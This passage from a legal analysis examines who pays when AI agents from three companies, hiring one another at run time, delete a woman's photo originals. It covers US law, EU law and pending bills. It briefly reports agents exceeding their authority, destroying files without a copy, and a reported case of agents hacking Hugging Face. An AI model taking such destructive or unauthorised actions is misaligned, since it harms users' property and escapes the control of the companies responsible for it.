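The choice of weights can matter as much as the evidence. Changing only the weights moves the largest share from B to A and raises A's part of the bill from 4,200 to 6,000 euros.

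Hu and colleagues leave it to the people responsible for governance in each field to set the weights and record them before deployment. How to do this well remains an open research question. The entries also require human judgement about authority, duties and what each party could foresee. In the paper's worked example, a monitoring program flags warning signs in an agent's web browsing, such as a badly chosen search. Hu and colleagues explain which entries for the tool's developer and the platform's operator this evidence would support, but don't calculate final shares.

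They expect disagreement about the weights, and argue that open disagreement is better than hiding the value judgements inside a single number. This argument is good where some body can settle the disagreement. A marketplace could publish weights in its terms and require every operator to accept them, although the operators would have more influence over those terms than their customers would. On an open market, A didn't know that C was in the chain, so the two companies could not have agreed on weights beforehand. After the loss, each would prefer the weights that reduced its own share.

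The woman has no reason to care how the companies divide the bill, as long as someone pays it. Some legal systems provide for joint and several liability, which would let her recover the whole 12,000 euros from one liable company. That company could then seek contributions from the others.

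## United States law applied to a chain of three companies

In the United States, mostly state law would decide whether the woman could recover her 12,000 euros. Lawmakers have written few rules for AI agents, so a court would start from older rules about careless companies, contractors and defective products. Many of these appear in the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of court-made law, which judges often follow but don't have to. Suppose the woman and all three companies are in California.

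Her simplest claim would be against A for breach of contract, because A took on a job that included keeping every original. A company usually stays bound by its promise when it gives the work to someone else. But software companies often cap their liability at the price of the service, and a court might enforce that cap. She has no contract with B or C, so to claim from them she would need tort law, which covers wrongs that don't depend on a contract.

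### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the woman would have to prove that a company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her loss. The court would judge the companies' conduct because an AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't owe a duty.

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while the industry is still working out what reasonable safety practice is.

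The woman could accuse each company of something different. A passed on the power to delete without any limit on its use. B ran an agent that dropped a customer's condition, and C ran one that erased old files without keeping a temporary copy. To judge whether C was careless, a court might use a test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution and

cost of the precaution < probability of the loss × size of the loss.

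Suppose keeping deleted files for 30 days would cost C 3 euros per job, and one job in 1,000 destroys files that cost 12,000 euros to recover. The expected loss is 12 euros per job, so C should have spent the 3 euros. Courts rarely do this calculation with actual figures, and C may not know how often its agent makes this mistake.

Negligence also leaves some losses with the victim. If C had kept the files for 30 days and the woman had noticed on day 35, C might have taken reasonable care, and in that case she would have no claim against it. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from agents.

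A company can also be negligent in choosing a contractor if the work could do damage when done badly. A's agent may have picked B's agent after reading only its Agent Card. But the woman would have to show that a proper check would have led A to reject B, so her claim would fail if B had a good record. The claim would be stronger on an open market where A relied only on public ratings, because Xiong and colleagues traced many such ratings to coordinated reviewers.

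### Employees and contractors

Under the rule of respondeat superior, an employer has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. If three employees of A had tidied the archive, the woman could have sued A without knowing which of them forgot her condition.

An employer's vicarious liability fits AI agents badly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that it applies only when the employee has committed a tort. An agent has no legal duties to breach, so a court would have to treat it as an imaginary human employee, and the institute warns that this could hide important differences between agents and people. If courts refuse, a company could reduce its liability by replacing a careless employee with an equally careless agent, as long as it had tested the agent properly.

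The rule also doesn't normally apply between businesses. A company that hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's negligence, because it orders a result and leaves the contractor to decide how to do the work. There are several exceptions.

| Exception | When the hiring company pays | How it applies to A |
|---|---|---|
| Retained control | It keeps control over how the contractor works and uses that control carelessly | A could send B's agent new instructions but couldn't see how it worked |
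| Dangerous work | The work is especially dangerous, such as blasting | Deleting files probably doesn't qualify |
| Duties that it can't delegate | The law gives it a duty that it can't pass to anyone else | A court would have to find such a duty for stored family files |
| Apparent provider | The customer reasonably believes that the hiring company is doing the work itself | The woman dealt only with A and had never heard of B or C |

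The apparent-provider exception looks the most promising for her. Courts have used it against hospitals whose emergency doctors were independent contractors, because patients had assumed the hospital was treating them. But A could weaken her case by stating in its terms that it uses other companies' agents. She would still have to prove that B or C was negligent.

### The rule on subagents

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. Company A, but not its software, could therefore be the woman's legal agent.

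Section 3.15 of that Restatement defines a subagent as someone whom a legal agent appoints to do work that the agent had agreed to do for the principal, with the agent responsible to the principal for that person's conduct. If A is the woman's legal agent and B is A's subagent, A is responsible to her for B's mistakes. B's appointment of C would work the same way, so A could also be responsible for C's mistakes.

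The main difficulty is showing that A was the woman's legal agent. A photo lab that develops a customer's film sells a service, and nobody would call it the customer's agent. Legal agents owe their principals loyalty and obedience, and A might disclaim both duties in its terms. B might also have agreed to work only for A, which would make it A's contractor. Section 3.15 doesn't settle this, because its definition of a subagent includes the responsibility that the woman is trying to prove.

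A legal agent also needs authority to appoint a subagent, and the woman never agreed to B. Lacking that authority would not necessarily help A, though, since a legal agent can be liable to its principal for exceeding its authority.

The fact that no person at A chose B matters less. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two companies' programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it. Courts have also shown some willingness to treat the company behind a program as a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let job applicants sue a software company on the theory that employers had delegated screening applications to it. However, the case concerns discrimination law, and the judge decided only whether the claim could go ahead.

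### Product liability

Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless, even to people who never bought anything from it. This would help the woman's case against B and C. But product liability generally doesn't cover services, and converting files may count as a service.

Courts are beginning to accept that some AI software is a product. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide. The court allowed the case to proceed, ruling that the app could count as a product because the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

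A company that makes one part of a product is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the company took a substantial role in building the part into the product and this made the product defective. C's converter might be defective by itself because it erased originals without a way to undo the deletion. B's agent might be too, because it lost a condition it had received. But if a court decided that each agent worked properly and only the combination failed, C would probably escape liability, because it had no role in designing the combination and didn't know A's agent was part of it.

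The company that assembles a finished product is normally responsible for all of it. Anita Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, doubts that this rule works for agents, because it assumes fixed parts that someone chose in advance, whereas the first agent picks its partners while running. A court would have to decide whether that agent's developer assembled a product whose parts it never specified.

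A court could answer that A designed the software that chose the parts, and that a car maker would not escape liability by letting a machine pick its suppliers. A could reply that a car maker can inspect the parts before it sells the car. A's agent delivered its result immediately, so A had no chance to examine C's work.

### Financial loss

A careless company may owe nothing if the victim has lost only money. In 2019, California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a large gas leak outside Los Angeles recover their lost income from the gas company. Negligence law mainly covers injury and property damage, and judges worry that allowing claims for purely financial losses could expose a company to unlimited claims over a single mistake.

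The woman would say that the 12,000 euros is the cost of repairing damaged property. Whether computer files count as property depends on the court and the type of claim. New York's highest court decided in 2007 that people can sue over the wrongful taking of electronic records just as they can over paper ones. In insurance disputes, a federal court in Arizona treated lost data as physical damage, but a federal appeals court in Virginia held that data isn't tangible property.

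If a California court decided that her loss was purely financial, she would need an exception. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor hired by a county was late in renovating a building. California's Supreme Court let a restaurant that rented space there sue the contractor for lost business, although the two had no contract. The court considered, among other things, whether the work was meant to affect the restaurant and how foreseeable the harm was. The woman could make the same argument against B, whose agent had read that someone wanted the originals kept. C could answer that nobody had told it about such a person.

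She might have recovered less if the originals had been lost for good, because family photographs have almost no market price and courts usually ignore their sentimental value.

### One company for the whole loss, or a share from each

If the woman proves that several companies are liable, state law determines how much each one owes her. In California, each owes all of her economic loss, including repair costs, but only its own share of harm such as distress. In Texas, a company generally owes more than its share only if it bears over half the responsibility. In Arizona, each company generally owes only its share.

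Suppose a jury assigns 15% of the fault to A, 55% to B and 30% to C. The table shows how much she could collect, in euros, depending on which companies she can find that are able to pay.

| Companies able to pay | California | Texas | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| A and B | 12,000 | 12,000 | 8,400 |
| Only A | 12,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Only C | 12,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 |

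In California, the company that pays bears the risk of not recovering the others' shares, while in Arizona the woman bears that risk. An Arizona jury can also assign fault to a company that nobody has sued, which gives A a reason to blame a company the woman can't find.

A company that wasn't at fault doesn't have to pay under these rules, so if the jury finds that only C was at fault, she can't use them to collect from A or B in any of the three states. If the jury decides that she was 10% to blame for giving A's agent full access, her total falls to 10,800 euros. The methods of measuring causal shares could help a jury set its percentages.

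### California's AB 316

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) removed one defence that companies might try. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025. It added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, which has been in force since 1 January 2026.

In a lawsuit alleging that AI caused harm, the section bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". Air Canada made a similar argument before a Canadian tribunal, claiming that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and held the airline liable.

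In the archive case, B could not defend itself by saying that its agent had decided alone to leave out the condition. The law covers any defendant who used AI that the victim says caused the harm, so all three companies could lose this defence at once. This answers Srinivasan's objection that the law doesn't specify which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact. A has the best argument for keeping the defence, because its agent deleted nothing and A could say that it never "used" C's agent.

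The larger gap is that *Civil Code section 1714.46* doesn't settle who pays. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A could say it had no way to foresee C's involvement. B could point out that C's agent gave the delete command, and C that B's agent never mentioned the originals. None of them would be blaming an autonomous machine. The section also creates no new claim, so the woman would still have to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability.

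Courts will also have to distinguish between two similar arguments. A company may not argue that its agent acted by itself, but it may still try to show that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do.

### Rules written for a single agent

Srinivasan argues more broadly that current rules fit cases where a known developer builds a system, a company deploys it and a person directs it, but not a chain that agents put together themselves. She argues that employer's liability fails here because no principal authorised the specific actions. She accepts that the companies could be jointly liable in theory, but thinks a victim could hardly prove which agent caused the harm without a record of each handoff.

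An employer is liable for careless acts that are part of an employee's job, even if it never specifically authorised them, so the missing authorisation doesn't prevent the rule from applying. The independence of the three companies is a more serious obstacle.

American courts also have ways to help victims who can't tell which defendant hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and one of them hit him. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot wasn't his. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The same court let his case proceed against the doctors and nurses who had looked after him, and left them to explain what had happened. The law professor Anat Lior says in Axios that a court can similarly infer fault from the fact that a self-driving car ran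 a red light, without examining the car's data.

These cases would help the woman if she could bring A, B and C into court. But the hunter knew who had fired, and the patient knew which hospital he was in. The woman knows only A. She could sue A and use the court's power to demand documents to learn about B and then C. Each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, and this search could easily cost more than 12,000 euros. Srinivasan is therefore right that records are important, even if the legal rules are more flexible than she suggests.

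She proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what it received and produced, and who built it. She also wants a standard identity that links each agent to its developer, and a rule for dividing liability between companies. One option she lists is to presume that the first agent's developer is mainly responsible.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more confident in existing tools. They use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as agents that exceed their authority or serve someone else's interests. They don't want courts to apply it directly to software, which they say is "not the best way to understand AI Agents". They argue that much of the answer lies in the interfaces through which agents reach other companies' systems, because a company can decide there what an agent may do, as the woman's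 storage provider could have done. But their approach is better at preventing losses than at deciding who pays for those that still happen.

Allen and Gamper reject both legal personality for AI and the view that it is a "mere tool", according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They insist that liability must end with a person or an organisation. This rules out holding C's agent liable, but any of the three companies could be.

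Judges have had little opportunity to choose between these views. Neither Srinivasan nor Axios cites a court decision about harm caused by an agent that another company's agent had hired. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that even for rogue agents in general, few precedents establish who has to pay.

### The Hugging Face lawsuit

A lawsuit is much simpler when everyone knows who operated the agents. Lopez (2026) observes in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue over the Hugging Face break-in because the agents were OpenAI's.

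California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for someone who endangers or disturbs the public. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

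The parties can therefore argue about what OpenAI should have done without first establishing whose agents were involved. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". In the archive case, the argument about foreseeability would differ for each company, because each had received different information.

Knowing who the operator is doesn't guarantee a conviction either. Under the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). No one at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. One lawyer told Johnson that companies can no longer claim ignorance after several such incidents. The law would help the woman even less, because C's agent had valid permission to delete her files.

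### Federal proposals

Congress could replace differing state laws with a single rule, but its members disagree about whether new rules are needed. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework that would protect developers from liability when a third party misuses their tools. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants more regulation and disagrees with the White House and much of his party.

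Senator Josh Hawley has co-sponsored two of the proposals. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Deployers, roughly the operators in a chain, would be liable only in certain circumstances, such as when they substantially modify a system or deliberately misuse it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The AI Agent Accountability Act would make both operators and developers liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

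The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft from March 2026, would come closer to helping the woman. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it would cover property damage and financial harm, and make a developer and a deployer jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm. It would also stop companies from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that in October Representative Lori Trahan released the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

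| Proposal | Standing | Likely effect on the archive case |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Bill, introduced September 2025 | Claims against the agents' developers if their products were defective; fewer against operators |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Draft, March 2026 | Full recovery from a developer or deployer that contributed |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill, announced October 2026 | Probably none, since C's agent had permission |
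| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Possibly easier claims against the developers of B's and C's agents |

Most of these proposals cover one AI system, its developer and the company that deploys it. The woman's files passed through three systems, each of which may have had its own developer and deployer. A rule that makes C and the developer of C's agent jointly liable doesn't necessarily make B liable with them. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, goes further by allowing joint and several liability for developers, distributors and deployers. But it too refers to a single "value chain", and a court would have to decide whether companies whose agents hired each other belong to one.

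Another Senate bill, S. 5051, is closer to Srinivasan's requests for logs and identities. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would have NIST find or develop standards for limited consent that users can withdraw, and for checking an agent's identity and actions. With records of which agents acted and what they did, the woman might have learned about B and C without a lawsuit. The firm still expects disputes over who is liable when an agent follows an ambiguous instruction or exceeds its authority.

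## European Union law along the chain

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the woman could claim against a company for damage from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The directive also counts software as a product and the deletion of private files as damage, which removes two of her difficulties in California. It applies from 9 December 2026, so no court has yet interpreted it, and lawyers can rely only on its text when they argue about how it applies to agents that hire each other.

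Suppose now that the woman and all three companies are in Germany, and that each company developed the agent it runs and launched it after that date.

### Deleted files as damage

EU laws open with recitals, explanatory passages that guide judges but don't bind them. Recital 13 of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the version of the same law sent for signature, extends the definition of a product to software used through the cloud. It also treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The companies therefore can't escape liability by pointing out that the woman never installed anything.

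They could still argue that they sell services, which the directive doesn't cover as such. The woman would answer that software did the whole job, and that article 4 counts a company as a manufacturer even if it develops a product only for its own use. Her argument looks stronger, because otherwise a software company could avoid liability by running its program for customers instead of selling them a copy.

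Article 6 of the directive lists the types of damage that count, and recital 20 gives an example almost identical to her case, in which files are deleted from a hard drive, and includes the cost of recovering them. A also couldn't cap its liability at the price of the service, because article 15 forbids such terms. But small changes to the facts would leave her without a claim under the directive.

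| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 euros to recover private family files | Yes | Private data, including recovery costs |
| The same files, if she also used them in her work as a photographer | No | Even partly professional use excludes data |
| The same bill for a photo studio run as a company | No | Only people can claim, and the data is professional |
| Files that she can restore from a backup at no cost | No | No financial loss |
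| A ticket that an agent bought from the wrong city | No | Purely financial loss |
| Distress at losing the pictures | Depends on the country | National law decides |

The rule on mixed use is stricter for data than for objects. If a defective charger destroyed a camera that its owner used both at work and on holiday, the owner could claim for the camera. Lawmakers excluded data used partly for work because they feared too many lawsuits.

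### What makes an agent defective

Under article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test concerns safety, not how well the product works, so B could argue that an agent that drops a condition from a message is a poor product but not an unsafe one. However, destroying data now counts as damage, so a court could hardly exclude the protection of data from its idea of safety.

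C has a better argument, because its agent followed the request it received. The woman could reply that a safe converter keeps the old files until someone confirms that they can be deleted. Courts must also consider how a product may be affected by other products that people will foreseeably use with it. C could foresee that other companies' agents would sometimes send incomplete requests, and A could foresee that some agents would misuse a power to delete.

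A would gain little from a warning about data loss in its terms, because warnings don't make a defective product safe. A company also couldn't avoid liability by blaming its agent's unpredictability. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

A manufacturer can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. B would struggle to prove this, since Eon's engineers had already described how handoffs lose information. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, a survey by Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025, updated August 2026), reports that Finland's draft law doesn't offer this defence.

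### Component, related service or separate product

Whether A has to pay for a defect in B's or C's agent depends on how a court classifies an agent hired at run time. A component is any item, physical or not, that is part of a product or connected to it. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component if the connection was within its control, meaning that it made the connection itself or agreed to someone else making it.

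B's agent exchanged messages with A's agent and used access that A's agent passed on, so the two were connected in the ordinary sense. The dispute would be about control, and A would rely on recital 18, under which a manufacturer doesn't agree to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or not forbidding it. A built an agent that could hire others, but nobody at A had heard of B.

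The woman has the better argument about B's agent. She would answer that this passage is about connections that other people make, whereas A's own software chose B's agent, sent it the work and gave it access to her files. She could also point to an example in recital 50, in which a company that advertises a television as including a video app is liable for defects in the app even if the customer has to download it from another company's website. Similarly, A offered to tidy the whole archive without telling her that it would need B.

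Her argument about C's agent is weaker, because B's agent hired it. She would have to persuade the court that C's agent was a component of B's, which was in turn a component of A's, making A liable for both. The directive neither confirms nor excludes such a chain of components. A's defence would be much stronger if it had forbidden B's agent to subcontract.

A related service is a digital service without which a product can't perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. It counts as a component if it is within the manufacturer's control. If a court decided that C sells a service, the directive would cover C's work only if it were a related service. The definition seems to fit C's work because B's agent couldn't compare the old files without a converter. It seems to fit even though B's agent could have hired a different converter, since the maker of a navigation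 system can also change its supplier of traffic data.

The third possibility is that all three agents are separate products. Each company developed its agent alone and launched it without knowing about the others, and each agent can work for many customers. Each company would then be liable only for defects in its own agent.

| Status of the hired agents | A pays for defects in | B pays for defects in | C pays for defects in |
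|---|---|---|---|
| Components, or related services, within the hiring company's control | Its own agent, B's and perhaps C's | Its own agent and C's | Its own agent, unless B's design or instructions were to blame |
| Separate products | Its own agent | Its own agent | Its own agent |

C might be better off if its agent counts as a component rather than a separate product. Article 11 exempts a component's maker from liability if the defect in the larger product comes from that product's design or from its manufacturer's instructions. C could try to use this exemption because its agent followed B's incomplete request. The lawmakers were probably thinking of a car maker that sends drawings to a supplier, and a court would have to decide whether a message between two agents counts as an instruction from one manufacturer to another. If C's agent is a separate product, C can't use the exemption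 and has to show that its agent wasn't defective.

Scholars also disagree about who should be responsible for a chain of agents. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the main responsibility for protecting the user on the agent that organises the service, as a stand-in for its designer. In the archive case, that would be A. *Law at the Speed of AI* instead proposes registering which company controls each layer of an AI system, so that the company controlling a failed layer can be held liable. B could then be held liable for the dropped condition, but only if the companies had registered the layers beforehand.

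If more than one company is liable, article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, as California law would for her repair costs. Under article 13, a company owes her no less when someone else also contributed to the loss, although a court can reduce her claim if she was at fault. National law decides how the companies divide the compensation between them.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The woman normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. She has the bill from the data-recovery firm but not the logs, which the companies hold. Under article 9, once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company she is suing to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the company to present the evidence in a form she can understand, and can protect trade secrets,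 for example by limiting who sees them.

A's records would identify B. But the directive leaves disclosure by companies she isn't suing to national law, so she might have to add B to the lawsuit to get its records and learn about C. In Germany, the losing side normally pays the winner's legal costs, so suing a company just to see its logs is risky. She has three years to sue each company, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and that company's identity, but the logs may not be kept nearly that long.

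If a company doesn't disclose evidence when it has to, the court presumes that its product was defective. This would put pressure on B to show its messages, but the duty covers only evidence that B still has. If B routinely deletes messages after 30 days, it could say it has nothing to disclose. A court might still presume a defect if the law had required the product to keep logs, but the law probably doesn't require that for an agent that tidies photographs.

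Three other presumptions could help her.

- The court presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.
- If she has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage when damage of that kind is typical of such a defect.
- If proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

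The companies can rebut all of these presumptions. The first would help her most if the three agents were one product, because she asked A's agent to keep the originals and they disappeared, which looks like an obvious malfunction. If the agents are separate products, A can say that its agent passed on her condition correctly, and C can say that its agent did what B's agent asked.

The third presumption is meant partly for AI. Recital 48 mentions machine learning, and claimants can show that proof is too difficult without having to explain how an AI system works. But in the archive case, the difficulty may come from a deleted message rather than the technology. Article 10 refers to difficulties "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", so other causes may also count, but no court has decided whether they do.

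She would also have to show which product was probably defective. Suppose the surviving evidence suggests that exactly one agent was defective, with a 45% chance that it was B's, 35% that it was C's and 20% that it was A's. If "likely" means more than 50% and the agents are separate products, she would lose against each company. But if B's and C's agents are components of A's product, it doesn't matter which one failed, and she could recover everything from A. When evidence is missing, the outcome under the directive therefore depends heavily on how courts classify the agents.

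The details will vary between countries. According to Freeman and colleagues, Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to create new documents from its existing information, such as a timeline of the handoffs. Finland's draft limits orders to how existing evidence is presented and doesn't let courts enforce them with fines. But Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make that presumption easier to obtain.

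### Unknown and foreign companies

A victim who can't identify a manufacturer in the EU can ask the product's distributor to name a responsible company or the distributor's own supplier. If the distributor doesn't do so within a month, it becomes liable itself. The same rule can apply to an online platform where consumers buy from traders, if the platform appears to be the seller. But it probably wouldn't apply to a marketplace for agents, because the buyer of B's service was A's agent, not a consumer.

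If C were outside the EU, the woman could also claim from the importer, meaning whoever first places a foreign product on the EU market. She might argue that B became the importer when its agent hired C's for a job in Germany. B would reply that it only used C's agent and never supplied it to anyone. Courts will have to decide whether hiring an agent counts as importing it.

### Countries that have adopted the rules

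Each country has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, because it doesn't apply directly. Germany's parliament did so on 8 October and the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, as Januschewsky reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. The table shows the other countries' positions as Reed Smith reported them in late summer, so some may have acted since.

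| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

If a country misses the deadline for writing the directive into national law, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Judges still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state for acting late.

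The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products. It did not mention software, and lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. If C had launched its agent in 2025, the woman might therefore have no claim under the new rules. She could argue that a later update had made the agent a new product, because recital 40 treats a substantially modified product as new. Where product safety law sets no test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Replacing the model inside an agent might qualify. But a developer whose first assessment covered such upgrades could say that it had foreseen the change.

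### Article 25 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives companies duties that apply before any harm occurs. It doesn't compensate victims. Its strictest duties apply to the provider of a high-risk AI system, roughly the company that develops it and offers it under its own name. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use but tidying photographs isn't, so these duties wouldn't have applied to A, B or C.

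The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current text on responsibilities along the value chain. A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one without changing its high-risk status, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

An agent could do the last of these without anyone at its company noticing. Suppose an employer's agent hires C's agent, which C offers only for converting documents, and asks it to rank 200 applicants by their CVs. The employer may have changed the purpose of C's agent and so become its provider. Article 25 expressly includes general-purpose systems, and a written instruction is often enough to give one a new use. This weakens the objection that the employer only sent a request and left the system unchanged. If the employer is the provider,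 it should have assessed the system before using it this way, but its agent could hardly have done so in the seconds before sending the request.

The original provider then loses that role for that system but has to help the new provider. Since an amendment in July 2026, this explicitly includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. A provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not become a high-risk one. C might be able to do this with a sentence in its Agent Card.

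Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool or service used in it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to meet its duties. Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need such an agreement, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

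Agents that have never dealt with each other could probably meet the formal requirements for such an agreement, since they can exchange and store standard terms in seconds. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, may publish voluntary model terms that operators could use. The content is harder to get right because the provider has to show that its system complies before putting it on the market, but its agent may choose a supplier months later. A promise of technical access also gives little assurance if the supplier is identified only by an anonymous wallet on an open market.

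Subcontracting makes this harder still. If B's agent helps to rank the applicants and hires C's agent, C also supplies a service used in the system, so the provider would appear to need an agreement with a company it has never heard of. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real value chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles set out in the Act. The safest solution for a provider is to let its agent hire only from companies that have signed such an agreement, and to forbid those companies to subcontract without approval, but its agent could then no longer hire on the open market.

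The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, including those in article 25. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Lawmakers attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

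### What national fault rules have to cover

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, after concluding that the Parliament and the member states were unlikely to agree.

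National law governs the cases that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, including the photo studio that loses its business files, the traveller with the wrong ticket, and claims against an operator that merely rents another company's agent. The results can differ between countries. Germany's general rule on fault protects certain interests, such as property and health, but usually not money alone, while France's covers any kind of damage caused by fault. A purely financial loss might therefore be recoverable in France but not in Germany.

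The studio's best claim in Germany would probably be under its contract with A. German contract law presumes that a company that breaks its promise was at fault unless it proves otherwise, and holds it responsible for the fault of others it uses to do the work. A might argue that an agent's mistake is nobody's fault if B and C had tested and supervised their agents properly. Courts would have to decide, much as in the United States, whether to treat software like a careless employee.

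Denmark plans to keep a stricter national rule, under which a distributor has to prove that it wasn't at fault once the victim has proved the defect, the damage and the link between them. If a Danish court treated A as a distributor of B's and C's agents, that burden would fall on A. Reed Smith expects disputes over whether the new directive allows Denmark to keep this rule.

The withdrawn proposal would have done little for the studio. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and the studio would generally still have had to show that a particular company was at fault before a court could presume that this fault had caused the AI's action. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a chain of agents would have gained more, because recruitment is a high-risk use and the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover discrimination.

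## Main-contractor liability, from supply chains to agents

Under both American and EU law, the woman may have to argue over whether A is responsible for what B's and C's agents did. The same problem arises in human supply chains, where a large company can give work to a small one, which passes some of it to an even smaller one. Some rules make the company at the top responsible for those below it. Rules from California, the EU and the UK differ in how much that company must have known or controlled before it has to pay.

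### Unpaid wages on California building sites

A main contractor on a building job in California usually hires other firms for parts of the work, such as the foundations or the wiring, and those firms may hire others. Before a 2017 law, workers whose employer didn't pay them could claim only from that employer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 597* (2025), an analysis of the law's latest revision, notes that some of these employers dissolved or became insolvent, while the main contractor kept the benefit of the unpaid work.

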